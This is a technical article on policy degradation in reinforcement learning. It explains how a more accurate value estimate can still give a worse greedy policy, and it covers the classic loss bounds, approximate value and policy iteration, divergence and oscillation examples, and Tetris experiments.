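# Policy degradation in value-function reinforcement learning: why a more accurate value estimate need not give a better policy

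## Value functions, greedy policies and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act over a series of steps. Many of its methods learn a value function, which estimates the future reward from each situation, and then follow the greedy policy, which takes the action that leads to the highest estimate. Policy degradation is a fall in the greedy policy's return (the reward it collects over time) during or after training that reduces the error of the value estimate.

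The shortest example comes from Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*. Two states, A and B, have true values 10 and 5. An estimate of 15 and 0 has a squared error of 25 at each state, but it still ranks A above B, so an agent choosing between the two correctly moves to A. An estimate of 7 and 8 has a squared error of only 9 at each state, but it ranks B above A, so the agent moves to the worse state.

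This result does not depend on squaring the errors, since the largest single error is also smaller in the second estimate, 3 against 5. The second estimate's gap between the states is closer to the true gap of 5, at −1 compared with 15 for the first. But the second estimate has the wrong sign for the gap, and a greedy choice between two states depends only on the sign.

### Decision processes, values and lookahead

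The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and an expected reward $r(s,a)$. Neither the probabilities nor the rewards depend on anything that happened before the current state. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

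There are two value functions for a policy, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines them in the now usual notation. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from starting in $s$, taking action $a$ first, and following $\pi$ after that. Both satisfy recursive equations named after Richard Bellman. For $V^\pi$ the equation is

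$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

and for the value $V^*$ of an optimal policy the average over actions becomes a maximum:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is a one-step lookahead, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest lookahead value. An agent that has learned $Q$ can skip the lookahead and compare its estimates, but one that has learned only $V$ needs to know the rewards and transition probabilities or have a simulator.

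The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and the overview's corridor example shows how small it can be. Five cells lie in a row, the episode ends at either end cell, and entering one particular end earns a reward of 1. From the middle cell, moving towards that end is worth $\gamma$, and moving away and then walking back is worth $\gamma^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the two values are 0.9 and 0.729, so the gap is 0.171. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases the values to 0.99 and about 0.970 but shrinks the gap to about 0.020. Underestimating the first value by 0.01 and overestimating the second by 0.01 is then enough to make a greedy agent move the wrong way.

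### Why exact values are safe

With exact values, acting greedily never hurts. Let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy for $V^\pi$. By the policy improvement theorem, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state, with a strict gain somewhere unless $\pi$ was already optimal. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the proof line by line. Write $T^\pi V$ for the one-step lookahead on $V$ when $\pi$ picks the action. Then:

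1. The greedy policy takes the maximising action, and the action of $\pi$ was one of the candidates, so $T^{\pi'}V^\pi \ge T^\pi V^\pi$ in every state.
2. $V^\pi$ solves the Bellman equation for $\pi$, so $T^\pi V^\pi = V^\pi$. Together with step 1 this gives $T^{\pi'}V^\pi \ge V^\pi$.
3. Raising the value of the next states can only raise a lookahead, so applying $T^{\pi'}$ again and again preserves the inequality. The repeated lookaheads converge to $V^{\pi'}$, which is therefore at least $V^\pi$.

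Step 2 is the one that breaks. Suppose the agent has only an estimate $\hat V = V^\pi + e$, where $e(s)$ is the error in state $s$. Step 1 still holds for $\hat V$, but $\hat V$ does not solve the Bellman equation for $\pi$, and carrying the error through the algebra leaves

$$T^{\pi'}V^\pi \;\ge\; V^\pi - \gamma\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(s')]\big).$$

The loss in one step is at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the expected error at the next state under the new policy and the expected error under the old one. An estimate that is 1,000 too high everywhere causes no loss, because the two errors cancel. The estimates of 7 for A and 8 for B are 3 too low and 3 too high, so the bound on the loss from switching from A to B is $6\gamma$. The actual loss is $5\gamma$.

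Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, regard this as a theoretical flaw in most algorithms that train approximate value functions, and they demonstrate it in a decision problem with only two states. The error bounds of the 1990s describe how far the one-step losses can add up over time.

### Function classes

This problem would disappear if the estimate could always reach the true values. With one stored number per state and enough data, training on the 10-and-5 example ends at 10 and 5, which gives the right ranking. But backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, too many to store in a table. Practical methods choose the estimate from a function class, the set of value functions that some fixed features or a neural network can represent. In a linear class the estimate is $\hat V(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state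 and $w$ is the list of weights to learn.

Suppose three states have a feature $x$ equal to 0, 1 and 2, and true values 0, 10 and 8. The class consists of all straight lines in $x$. From a fourth state, not used in the fit, an agent has to move to either $x=1$ or $x=2$, with the same immediate reward, so it should choose $x=1$. But the line with the least squared error gives the three states values of 2, 6 and 10, which ranks $x=2$ higher.

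Any line in the class that slopes downward ranks the two states correctly. One such line passes through 7, 6 and 5, and its squared errors sum to 74, against 24 for the best fit. If training starts from that line and tilts it steadily towards the best fit, the error falls the whole way. When the line is level, the error is 56 and the greedy choice switches from the right state to the wrong one. It stays wrong as the error falls further to 24.

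All the downward-sloping lines give the same greedy policy, so they form one greedy region of the parameter space, and the upward-sloping lines form another. Squared error contains no term for the border between these regions.

The same problem arises in reward learning, where a model predicts the reward of an action in a given context and there are no later steps to plan for. In a lower-bound proof, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) constructs a predictor that fits the absolute rewards better than another but reverses the true order of the actions. Its account of when ordinary regression fails this way is useful well beyond reward learning. Part of the reward depends only on the context, so it does not affect which action is best. Regression can wrongly attribute some of this baseline to the actions when the baseline varies across contexts, the data-collecting policy takes different actions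 in different contexts, and the function class cannot represent the baseline.

### Maximum error and weighted mean-squared error

How accurate an estimate is depends on how one adds up its errors over states, and the literature uses two measures. The maximum error is the largest gap anywhere, $\max_s |\hat V(s) - V(s)|$. The weighted mean-squared error is

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big(\hat V(s) - V(s)\big)^2,$$

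where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. When $\mu$ comes from following the current policy, it is the on-policy distribution.

If the maximum error is at most $\varepsilon$, the estimates can reverse the order of two actions in any state only if their true lookahead values differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. A small weighted squared error does not guarantee this, because an error of 100 in a state that accounts for one visit in 10,000 adds only 1 to the total.

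A change of policy is also likely to involve rarely visited states. The central point of Young and Sutton (2020), *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, is that an algorithm fits the values where the current policy goes, then compares them with values where it seldom or never goes, which can be essentially arbitrary. Unfortunately, the weighted error is the one that training can reduce, because experience arrives in proportion to visits. Most practical algorithms do not guarantee any bound on the maximum error.

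Changing the weights can change the greedy policy even when the states, values and function class stay the same. In the straight-line example, if the state at $x=0$ receives less than one-thirteenth as many visits as each of the other two, the best-fitting line slopes downward and the greedy choice is correct. Since the weights come from the policy, changing the policy can reverse the ranking that the next fit produces.

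### TD(λ)

Richard Sutton introduced temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), the best-known method for fitting a value function to experience, in 1988. After each step it computes the temporal difference $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, the amount by which that step changes the prediction. It then adjusts the weights in proportion to this difference, along the features of the current state and, with strength $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, along those of the state visited $k$ steps earlier. At λ = 0 only the current state's features count, and the target is itself partly an estimate. At λ = 1 the corrections add up so that each estimate moves towards the full return that followed. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that the weights converge with probability 1 if the features are linear, the step sizes are suitable and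 the states are sampled by following the policy. At the limit, the root of the weighted mean-squared error is at most $(1-\lambda\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest achievable with those features. At λ = 1 this factor is 1, so TD(1) finds the least weighted mean-squared error. At λ = 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100, though this is only an upper limit. If TD(1) gives a bad greedy policy under these conditions, poor convergence is therefore not the explanation.

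### Two algorithms

TD(λ) evaluates a policy. Finding a good one takes a loop around the evaluation, and most of the theory concerns two such loops. Approximate policy iteration runs as follows:

1. Start with some policy $\pi$.
2. Fit $\hat V$ to $V^\pi$ within the function class, usually by least weighted mean-squared error under the on-policy distribution of $\pi$.
3. Replace $\pi$ with the greedy policy for $\hat V$.
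4. Go back to step 2, and stop if the policy no longer changes.

Approximate value iteration never evaluates a policy in full:

1. Start with some estimate $\hat V$.
2. For each state, compute the target $\max_a [r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')]$, which is the Bellman optimality update.
3. Fit a new $\hat V$ to these targets within the function class.
4. Go back to step 2, and act greedily on the final estimate.

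Both loops succeed when the fits are exact. Exact policy iteration improves the policy every round until it reaches an optimal one, which it must do because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. Exact value iteration multiplies the maximum error by at most $\gamma$ per round. By Rawat's count, 459 rounds are enough to cut the error a hundredfold at $\gamma = 0.99$. Both guarantees can fail when the fitting step is restricted to a function class.

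### Three other things that go wrong

Policy degradation is easy to confuse with other failures of the same algorithms, such as divergence, in which the value estimate grows without bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe how temporal-difference learning can diverge when the sampled states do not follow the on-policy distribution or when the function class is nonlinear. The value error then grows, so a bad policy is expected. In policy degradation, the policy gets worse even though the value error shows no sign of a problem.

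Another phenomenon is endless switching between policies. Young and Sutton give an example in which each of two policies looks better under the value function fitted to the other, so approximate policy iteration alternates for ever between returns of 2 and 0. Every second switch lowers the return, so switching can overlap with policy degradation. But an algorithm can also switch for ever among good policies, or settle on a degraded one.

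Results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal from run to run, and a dip in a learning curve may mean only that the agent had unlucky data. Bertsekas (2011), in *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, separates deterministic pathologies, which come from approximating the value function, from stochastic ones, which come from simulation error. More data reduces the stochastic pathologies, but it would not change the straight line through 2, 6 and 10, which is already the best fit to exact values.

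## 1993 to 1996: how much a greedy policy can lose

A greedy policy with an inexact estimate can lose a little at every step, and when the discount factor is close to 1 a great many steps count. In the early 1990s most convergence theory assumed a table with one number per state, although Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program already used a neural network. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors in such an approximation could cause arbitrarily bad performance. They proved that they could not. If $\hat V$ has a maximum error of at most $\varepsilon$ as an estimate of the optimal values $V^*$, and $\pi$ is greedy on $\hat V$, then in every state

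$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee credited the result to a 1987 textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, whose version was looser by a factor of $\gamma$. Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird had derived related bounds in a 1993 technical report, and they returned to the subject in *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis included a proof in their 1996 book on approximate dynamic programming.

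### The proof

Let $L(s) = V^*(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the loss in state $s$, and let $z$ be the state where it is largest. In $z$, an optimal policy takes action $a$, and the greedy policy takes action $b$. Let $\mathbb{E}_a$ be the average over next states after action $a$.

1. The greedy policy prefers $b$, so $r(z,a) + \gamma\mathbb{E}_a[\hat V(s')] \le r(z,b) + \gamma\mathbb{E}_b[\hat V(s')]$.
2. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*$ everywhere. Putting $V^*-\varepsilon$ on the left can only lower that side, and putting $V^*+\varepsilon$ on the right can only raise that one, so the inequality survives. Rearranged, it limits how much worse $b$ is than $a$, if the agent acts optimally afterwards, to $2\gamma\varepsilon$.
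3. But the agent does not act optimally afterwards. It keeps following $\pi$, and loses a further $L(s')$ from the next state on, so $L(z) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b[L(s')]$.
4. No state has a larger loss than $z$. Hence $L(z) \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L(z)$, and solving for $L(z)$ gives the bound.

The agent loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ from one bad choice, but it may make one at every step, so its total loss is at most the discounted sum $2\gamma\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is $18\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

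Singh and Yee extended the argument to two related cases. If the agent's immediate rewards are also wrong by up to $c$, the numerator grows to $2\gamma\varepsilon + 2c$. If the agent has instead learned $Q$ to within $\varepsilon$, the bound is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The numerator has no $\gamma$ because the agent compares its $Q$ estimates directly, whereas a lookahead would first discount the estimates by one step.

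The analysis does not require averaging over next states. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (1996) extended it to minimax tasks, where an agent judges an action by its worst outcome. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound, with the same constant, for agents that weigh next states by a measure of risk. The proof needs only two properties of the lookahead: raising the next values never lowers it, and adding a constant to all of them raises it by $\gamma$ times that constant.

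### A case that reaches the bound

No better general bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ exists, because the loss equals this bound in some decision processes, including one with only two states. State 2 is absorbing, so the agent can never leave it, and it gives a reward of 0. In state 1 the agent can move to state 2 for a reward of 0 or stay for a reward of $-2\gamma\varepsilon$. It is optimal to move to state 2 immediately, so both states have an optimal value of 0.

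Now suppose the estimated value is $+\varepsilon$ for state 1 and $-\varepsilon$ for state 2. The lookahead value of leaving is $0 + \gamma(-\varepsilon) = -\gamma\varepsilon$, and the lookahead value of staying is $-2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon = -\gamma\varepsilon$. The two are equal, so if the agent breaks the tie in favor of staying, it stays forever and loses $2\gamma\varepsilon$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it loses 0.18 per step, for a total discounted loss of 1.8.

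The example does not depend on the tie. If staying costs 0.17 instead of 0.18, its lookahead value is −0.08 against −0.09 for leaving, so the agent strictly prefers to stay and loses 1.7. The example works because the two errors have opposite signs and the wrong choice returns the agent to the same state. In many real problems, a wrong move usually takes the agent to a different state, where its estimates may be better.

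This explains why sources seem to disagree about whether the bound is tight. Rawat describes it as worst-case and not tight in general, which is fair for a typical problem. Theorists who call it tight mean only that at least one problem attains it.

### Measuring the error without knowing the answer

As Williams and Baird pointed out, the bound is hard to apply because computing $\varepsilon$ requires $V^*$, the function that $\hat V$ is meant to estimate. A computable substitute is $\delta$, the largest change that one Bellman optimality update would make to $\hat V$ in any state. Evan Porteus showed in 1971 that $\varepsilon \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.

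Bounding the loss through $\varepsilon$ makes the bound larger than necessary by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $U$ be the estimate after one update. Starting from $U$, repeated optimality updates converge to $V^*$, and repeated lookahead with the greedy policy converges to $V^\pi$. In both cases the first step changes the value of any state by at most $\gamma\delta$, the next by at most $\gamma^2\delta$, and so on. Both $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ therefore lie within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $U$, and the loss is at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this bound is 1.8, while the bound through $\varepsilon$ is 18. But $\delta$ is still a maximum over all states, so an agent that learns from samples can only estimate it, and may miss the states that determine it.

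### Errors that feed into the next round

So far the estimate has simply been given. Approximate value iteration and approximate policy iteration build theirs over many rounds, with a fresh fitting error in each, and for both of them the guarantee weakens to an eventual loss of at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now stands for the largest fitting error in any state in any one round. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier rises from 198 to 19,800.

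In value iteration, the extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from fitting errors that accumulate over rounds. Each round, an exact update multiplies the maximum error by at most $\gamma$, then the fit adds up to $\varepsilon$. An error of $e$ therefore becomes at most $\gamma e + \varepsilon$, and over many rounds the error settles at or below $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Acting greedily on the resulting estimate can lose up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its error, because the loss accumulates over steps of acting.

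Policy iteration never estimates $V^*$ along the way, so the argument has to follow the policies:

1. Suppose the fit to $V^\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy for the fit. As in the proof above, the action of $\pi'$ falls short of the best lookahead on the true $V^\pi$ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$.
2. The best lookahead is at least as good as the action of $\pi$. Switching therefore costs at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ per step, and the new policy can be worse than the old one by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
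3. An exact lookahead would have cut the distance to $V^*$ by a factor of $\gamma$. Putting these together, if the old policy's worst loss against the optimum is $\ell$, the new policy's is at most $\gamma\ell + 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Over many rounds this recursion settles at or below $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Step 2 directly limits how much worse one round of policy iteration can make the policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fit accurate to 0.1 in every state, the policy's value can fall by as much as 1.8.

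In the survey *Approximate policy iteration*, Bertsekas (2011) attributes the policy-iteration bound to his 1996 book with Tsitsiklis and adds that it is usually conservative in practice. The algorithm often does not settle on one policy, but when it does, the much better bound $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ applies again. A settled policy is greedy on the estimate of its own value, so no other action can improve on it by more than $2\gamma\varepsilon$ in one step, and no loss carries over from earlier rounds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 100 times smaller than the general one.

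Changing what the agent executes can also recover most of that factor. *Nonstationary approximate modified policy iteration*, a conference paper from 2015, analyses policies that cycle through the last $m$ greedy policies, with a period of $m$ steps, instead of using only the newest. The bound becomes $2\gamma\varepsilon/\big((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)\big)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the multiplier is 19,800 for $m=1$, about 2,070 for $m=10$ and about 312 for $m=100$. The paper also proves that this bound is tight for every period, including the ordinary case $m=1$, and for all algorithms between value iteration and policy iteration. No sharper analysis of the standard algorithms can therefore remove the squared term.

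### What the bound leaves open

These results bound how far a policy can fall below the optimum, but they don't imply that the more accurate of two value estimates has the better greedy policy.

The two-state problem shows this when staying costs 0.17. If the estimate starts at 5 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, the maximum error is 10, the bound allows a loss of 180, and the greedy policy is optimal because leaving looks much better than staying. If training then moves the estimate in a straight line to 0.1 and −0.1, the maximum error falls throughout, from 10 to 0.1, and the bound falls from 180 to 1.8. The greedy policy stays optimal until the error is down to about 0.11, then switches to staying forever and loses 1.7.

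Bertsekas calls the idea that a more accurate estimate yields a better lookahead policy "reasonable but by no means self-evident", and warns that it may be false in a given problem. One reason the bounds are loose is that $\varepsilon$ includes any error common to all states, which is harmless. Subtracting the constant that makes the maximum error smallest removes this common error and replaces $\varepsilon$ by half the difference between the largest and the smallest error. In the example, that quantity still falls from 2.5 to 0.1 while the policy gets worse.

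A policy can fail at its task and still have a small loss. Singh and Yee mention this problem for tasks whose only aim is to reach a goal, and they advise choosing rewards and discount factors with it in mind. For example, if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is 50 steps away, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal value at the start is about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

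### The objections of Baxter and Bartlett

Singh and Yee saw the bound as a partial justification for approximating value functions. Baxter and Bartlett (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, used the same formula to argue the opposite. (The paper dates from a conference in 2000 and went online in 2025.) Since some problems attain the bound, even an accurate estimate can produce a bad policy when $\gamma$ is close to 1. They also gave two reasons not to dismiss this problem as only a worst case.

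Most algorithms minimise some mean-squared error rather than the maximum error, and a mean-squared error can stay small despite a large error in a rarely visited state. If one such state is off by 10, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound allows a loss of up to 1,980. From 2002 onwards, researchers found bounds in terms of average error, but these require extra conditions on the problem.

The other is that in many problems of practical interest the smallest achievable $\varepsilon$ is so large that the bound gives no information. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. Values then lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound drops below 100 only if $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.505, which means the error must be below about half a percent of the full range in every state. That accuracy is hard to reach in backgammon with a network of modest size.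 Baxter and Bartlett add that if $\varepsilon$ can be made as small as one likes, the estimate is hardly an approximation.

They also observe that a class of functions with no accurate value function may still contain a function whose greedy policy is optimal, because only the order of the successor states matters. The straight-line example, with true values of 0, 10 and 8, is such a case. The line with the least maximum error gives 3, 7 and 11. It is off by 3 everywhere and ranks the last two states wrongly, as the least-squares line did. The line through 7, 6 and 5 is off by as much as 7 but ranks them correctly. So even an algorithm that did minimise the maximum error would pick the wrong line here. Baxter and Bartlett concluded that one should minimise errors in the differences between state values or, as they preferred, search for a good policy directly.

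Their objections are strong against the bound as a practical guarantee, but they don't affect its limiting behaviour. For any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, the greatest possible loss goes to zero as the maximum error does, which answers Singh and Yee's worry that small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance. With finitely many states and actions, the loss is zero once $2\gamma\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between an optimal action and a worse one. In the two-state problem with a cost of 0.17, every estimate with a maximum error below 0.094 gives the optimal policy. Someone who keeps enlarging a function class, and fits it well in every state, will therefore end up with a good policy, though some policies along the way may be worse than the one they started from.

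## 1994 to 2013: approximate value iteration, oscillating policies and the Tetris results

The bounds for approximate value iteration assume that the fitting error stays below some $\varepsilon$ in every round, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Each fit supplies the targets for the next one, and in most practical versions the greedy policy also decides which states the next fit covers. In the 1990s researchers found that this loop can make the estimate diverge or the policy oscillate forever. Much of the later debate about how much this matters in practice concerned the video game Tetris.

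### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with no decisions in it at all. There are two states, both lead to state 2, and every reward is zero, so both true values are 0. The only feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The estimates are therefore $w$ and $2w$, and $w=0$ is exactly right. One round of approximate value iteration goes as follows:

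1. The next state is always state 2, which has an estimate of $2w$, so the Bellman update gives both states the target $2\gamma w$.
2. The least-squares fit picks the new weight $w'$ that minimises $(w' - 2\gamma w)^2 + (2w' - 2\gamma w)^2$.
3. Setting the derivative to zero gives $5w' = 6\gamma w$, so $w' = \tfrac{6\gamma}{5}\,w$.

If $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6, the weight grows without limit from any starting value except zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, the estimates are 1 and 2 and both targets are 1.8, so the update reduces the maximum error from 2 to 1.8. Fitting the weight to these targets then gives estimates of 1.08 and 2.16, which raises the maximum error to 2.16.

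The result depends on how heavily the fit weights each state. An agent that follows the transitions spends one step in state 1 and all its other steps in state 2. If the fit weights the states in those proportions, each round multiplies $w$ by about $\gamma$ and the estimate converges to zero. Fitting only at state 1 multiplies $w$ by $2\gamma$ each round.

Bertsekas had published a milder counterexample in 1994, in which the weights converge to a poor estimate even though the class contains a close one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy added that in problems with decisions, least-squares value iteration can produce a poor policy even if the class contains the optimal values.

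They also proved that some restricted classes are safe. The simplest divides the states into groups and stores one number per group, which each round replaces with an average of the group's targets. Averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two sets of targets, so the fit preserves the update's contraction by $\gamma$. If the optimal values within each group differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate converges to within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal values, and the greedy policy loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Each bound is tight for some problem.

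### Greedy regions

This guarantee requires the averaging weights to stay fixed. If they follow the current policy instead, the algorithm may switch for ever between policies.

Young and Sutton's example shows how such switching happens. From a start state, an agent goes left through B and then D, or right through C and then E, and the episode ends. There is no discounting, and the first move earns nothing. The true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E, so going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0. The function class assigns one value, $x$, to both B and E, and another, $y$, to both C and D. At the start the agent compares B with C, so it goes left if $x > y$ and right if $y > x$. The line $x = y$ separates the two greedy regions.

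An agent that goes left visits only B and D, and the best fit is $x = 0$, $y = 1$. With these parameters the agent goes right. It then visits only C and E, and the best fit is $x = 3$, $y = 2$, which makes it go left again. Approximate policy iteration therefore switches policy every round, even though the mean-squared error weighted by the on-policy distribution is zero after each fit.

Many algorithms adjust the weights in small steps and never complete a fit. Their updates on either side of the border pull the weights towards a point on the other side, so the weights end up hovering around the border. In this example, if each visited state's estimate moves slightly towards the return that followed, $x$ and $y$ both approach 1.5. The agent goes right about half the time, and its average return is 1. The estimates converge if the step sizes shrink, but the greedy policy keeps changing.

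*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) divides the weights of any linear class of $Q$ functions into greedy regions, within which the greedy policy is the same. Each region is a cone, because scaling all the weights by a positive number does not change the ranking of actions. Inside a region the average update varies smoothly with the weights, but it jumps at a border because the agent starts collecting different data.

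Their own demonstration uses two states, two actions and a linear function class that contains the optimal $Q$ function. They ran a simplified version of DQN three times from the same initial weights. The greedy policy for those weights was already optimal. One run ended at the optimal policy, another ended at a suboptimal one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal ones.

### SARSA stays within a region

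SARSA is named after the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. It moves $\hat Q(s,a)$ a small step towards $r + \gamma \hat Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. The agent usually takes the greedy action and occasionally a random one, so its policy changes whenever the weights cross a border.

In a 1996 internal report, Geoffrey Gordon showed that SARSA can oscillate between policies with different values. Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, adapted one of Gordon's examples, in which an agent chooses once among three actions. One action leads to a state that shares its estimate with another state, and only the other state can yield a reward of 1. Temporal-difference learning credits this reward to the wrong action, which then looks attractive. When the agent takes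 that action, it stops seeing the reward, so the estimate falls and the action stops looking attractive. Fitting to full returns stops the oscillation in this problem, but not in Young and Sutton's problem.

Four years later Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that oscillation is the worst that can happen to SARSA(0) with a linear class. The weights cannot diverge. The proof assumes that the policy changes only between episodes:

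1. Within an episode, SARSA(0) performs the TD(0) update for the current policy. On average this pulls the weights towards the point where they would settle if the policy never changed.
2. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many greedy policies, so there are finitely many such points.
3. Choose any centre and draw a large enough ball around it. From outside the ball, a pull towards any of the points also reduces the distance to the centre.
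4. Every policy therefore moves the weights inwards on average. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the weights converge to the ball with probability 1.

The same proof covers the state-value version of the algorithm, which Tesauro's backgammon program made popular. It does not cover the program itself, because the program's network is nonlinear. Q-learning has no such guarantee. It replaces $\hat Q(s',a')$ with the largest estimate in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there, and can diverge.

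Gordon wrote that the bound is too loose to give much reason to expect useful value estimates. In Young and Sutton's example, any ball that contains both fits includes weights for the policy worth 2 and weights for the policy worth 0. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) later bounded how fast a version of SARSA approaches its region, and showed that the region is fairly small if the rewards are not too large. The analysis covers policies with any finite sensitivity to the estimates, but not strictly greedy policies, which can change abruptly.

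In a 1999 list of open problems, Sutton noted that SARSA seemed to chatter near good policies and that this could be quite satisfactory in practice. But he asked, "What can be assured about the quality of the chattering solution?" Gopalan and Thoppe offer a framework for answering this question using differential inclusions, which allow several update directions at a border.

### Value iteration without a fixed point

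A fixed point of approximate value iteration is an estimate that one update and one fit leave unchanged. If none exists, the algorithm cannot converge. De Farias and Van Roy (2000), in *Fixed Points of Approximate Value Iteration and Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that a fixed point may not exist when the fit uses the on-policy distribution of the greedy policy.

If there is only one weight, we can plot its value after a round against its value before. A fixed point is where this curve meets the diagonal. A continuous curve that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross it, but a curve with a jump may not. The Bellman optimality update is continuous, and so is the fit as long as the weighting of states stays the same. But the on-policy distribution changes abruptly at the border of a greedy region, which makes the curve jump. Young and Sutton's example has no fixed point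 for this reason. The only candidates are the fits for the two policies, and each lies in the region where the other policy is greedy.

De Farias and Van Roy's variant replaces the greedy policy with a randomised one. This policy gives higher probability to actions with higher estimated values, and its probabilities vary smoothly as the estimates change. The update averages over the policy's actions, and the fit uses its state distribution. This smoothness guarantees at least one fixed point. At any such point, the average update of a version of temporal-difference learning with exploration is also zero.

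A fixed point can still give a poor policy. In Young and Sutton's example, as the randomness in this variant shrinks, its fixed point approaches one where the agent goes right only about 29% of the time and earns an average return of 0.59. Ordinary value iteration with equal, fixed weights for all four states also converges, to $x = 4/3$ and $y = 2/3$. With these values, a greedy agent always goes left and earns 0.

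There may also be several fixed points. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) gives a problem in which the linear class contains the true $Q$ function but Q-learning has two fixed points, whether training uses the greedy policy or a randomised policy close to it. Of ten runs started from the same weights, one approached a different point from the other nine.

Fixed weights avoid the jump, and Bertsekas recommends fixed-weight averaging over groups partly because it does not oscillate. However, Van Roy found in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that the bound on the loss at a fixed point improves when the weights match the state distribution of the resulting policy. Such weights can also eliminate the fixed point, in which case the bound does not apply.

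### Tetris with 22 features

In Tetris, pieces of seven shapes fall one at a time onto a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The player chooses where each piece lands, full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. In the research version, the player sees the current piece but not the next one, and the score is the number of rows removed. The board has about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ configurations, too many to store a value for each in a table. But a program can compute exactly which board each placement produces, so it can score those boards and choose the best.

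Tsitsiklis and Van Roy seem to have been the first to apply approximate dynamic programming to Tetris. They used two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes, and stored one value for each combination. A player using a formula they wrote by hand from the same features removed an average of 31 rows per game. Value iteration on the boards this player visited averaged 32 rows, while value iteration on randomly generated boards averaged 11 with the same features and algorithm. They concluded that the choice of sampled states is important.

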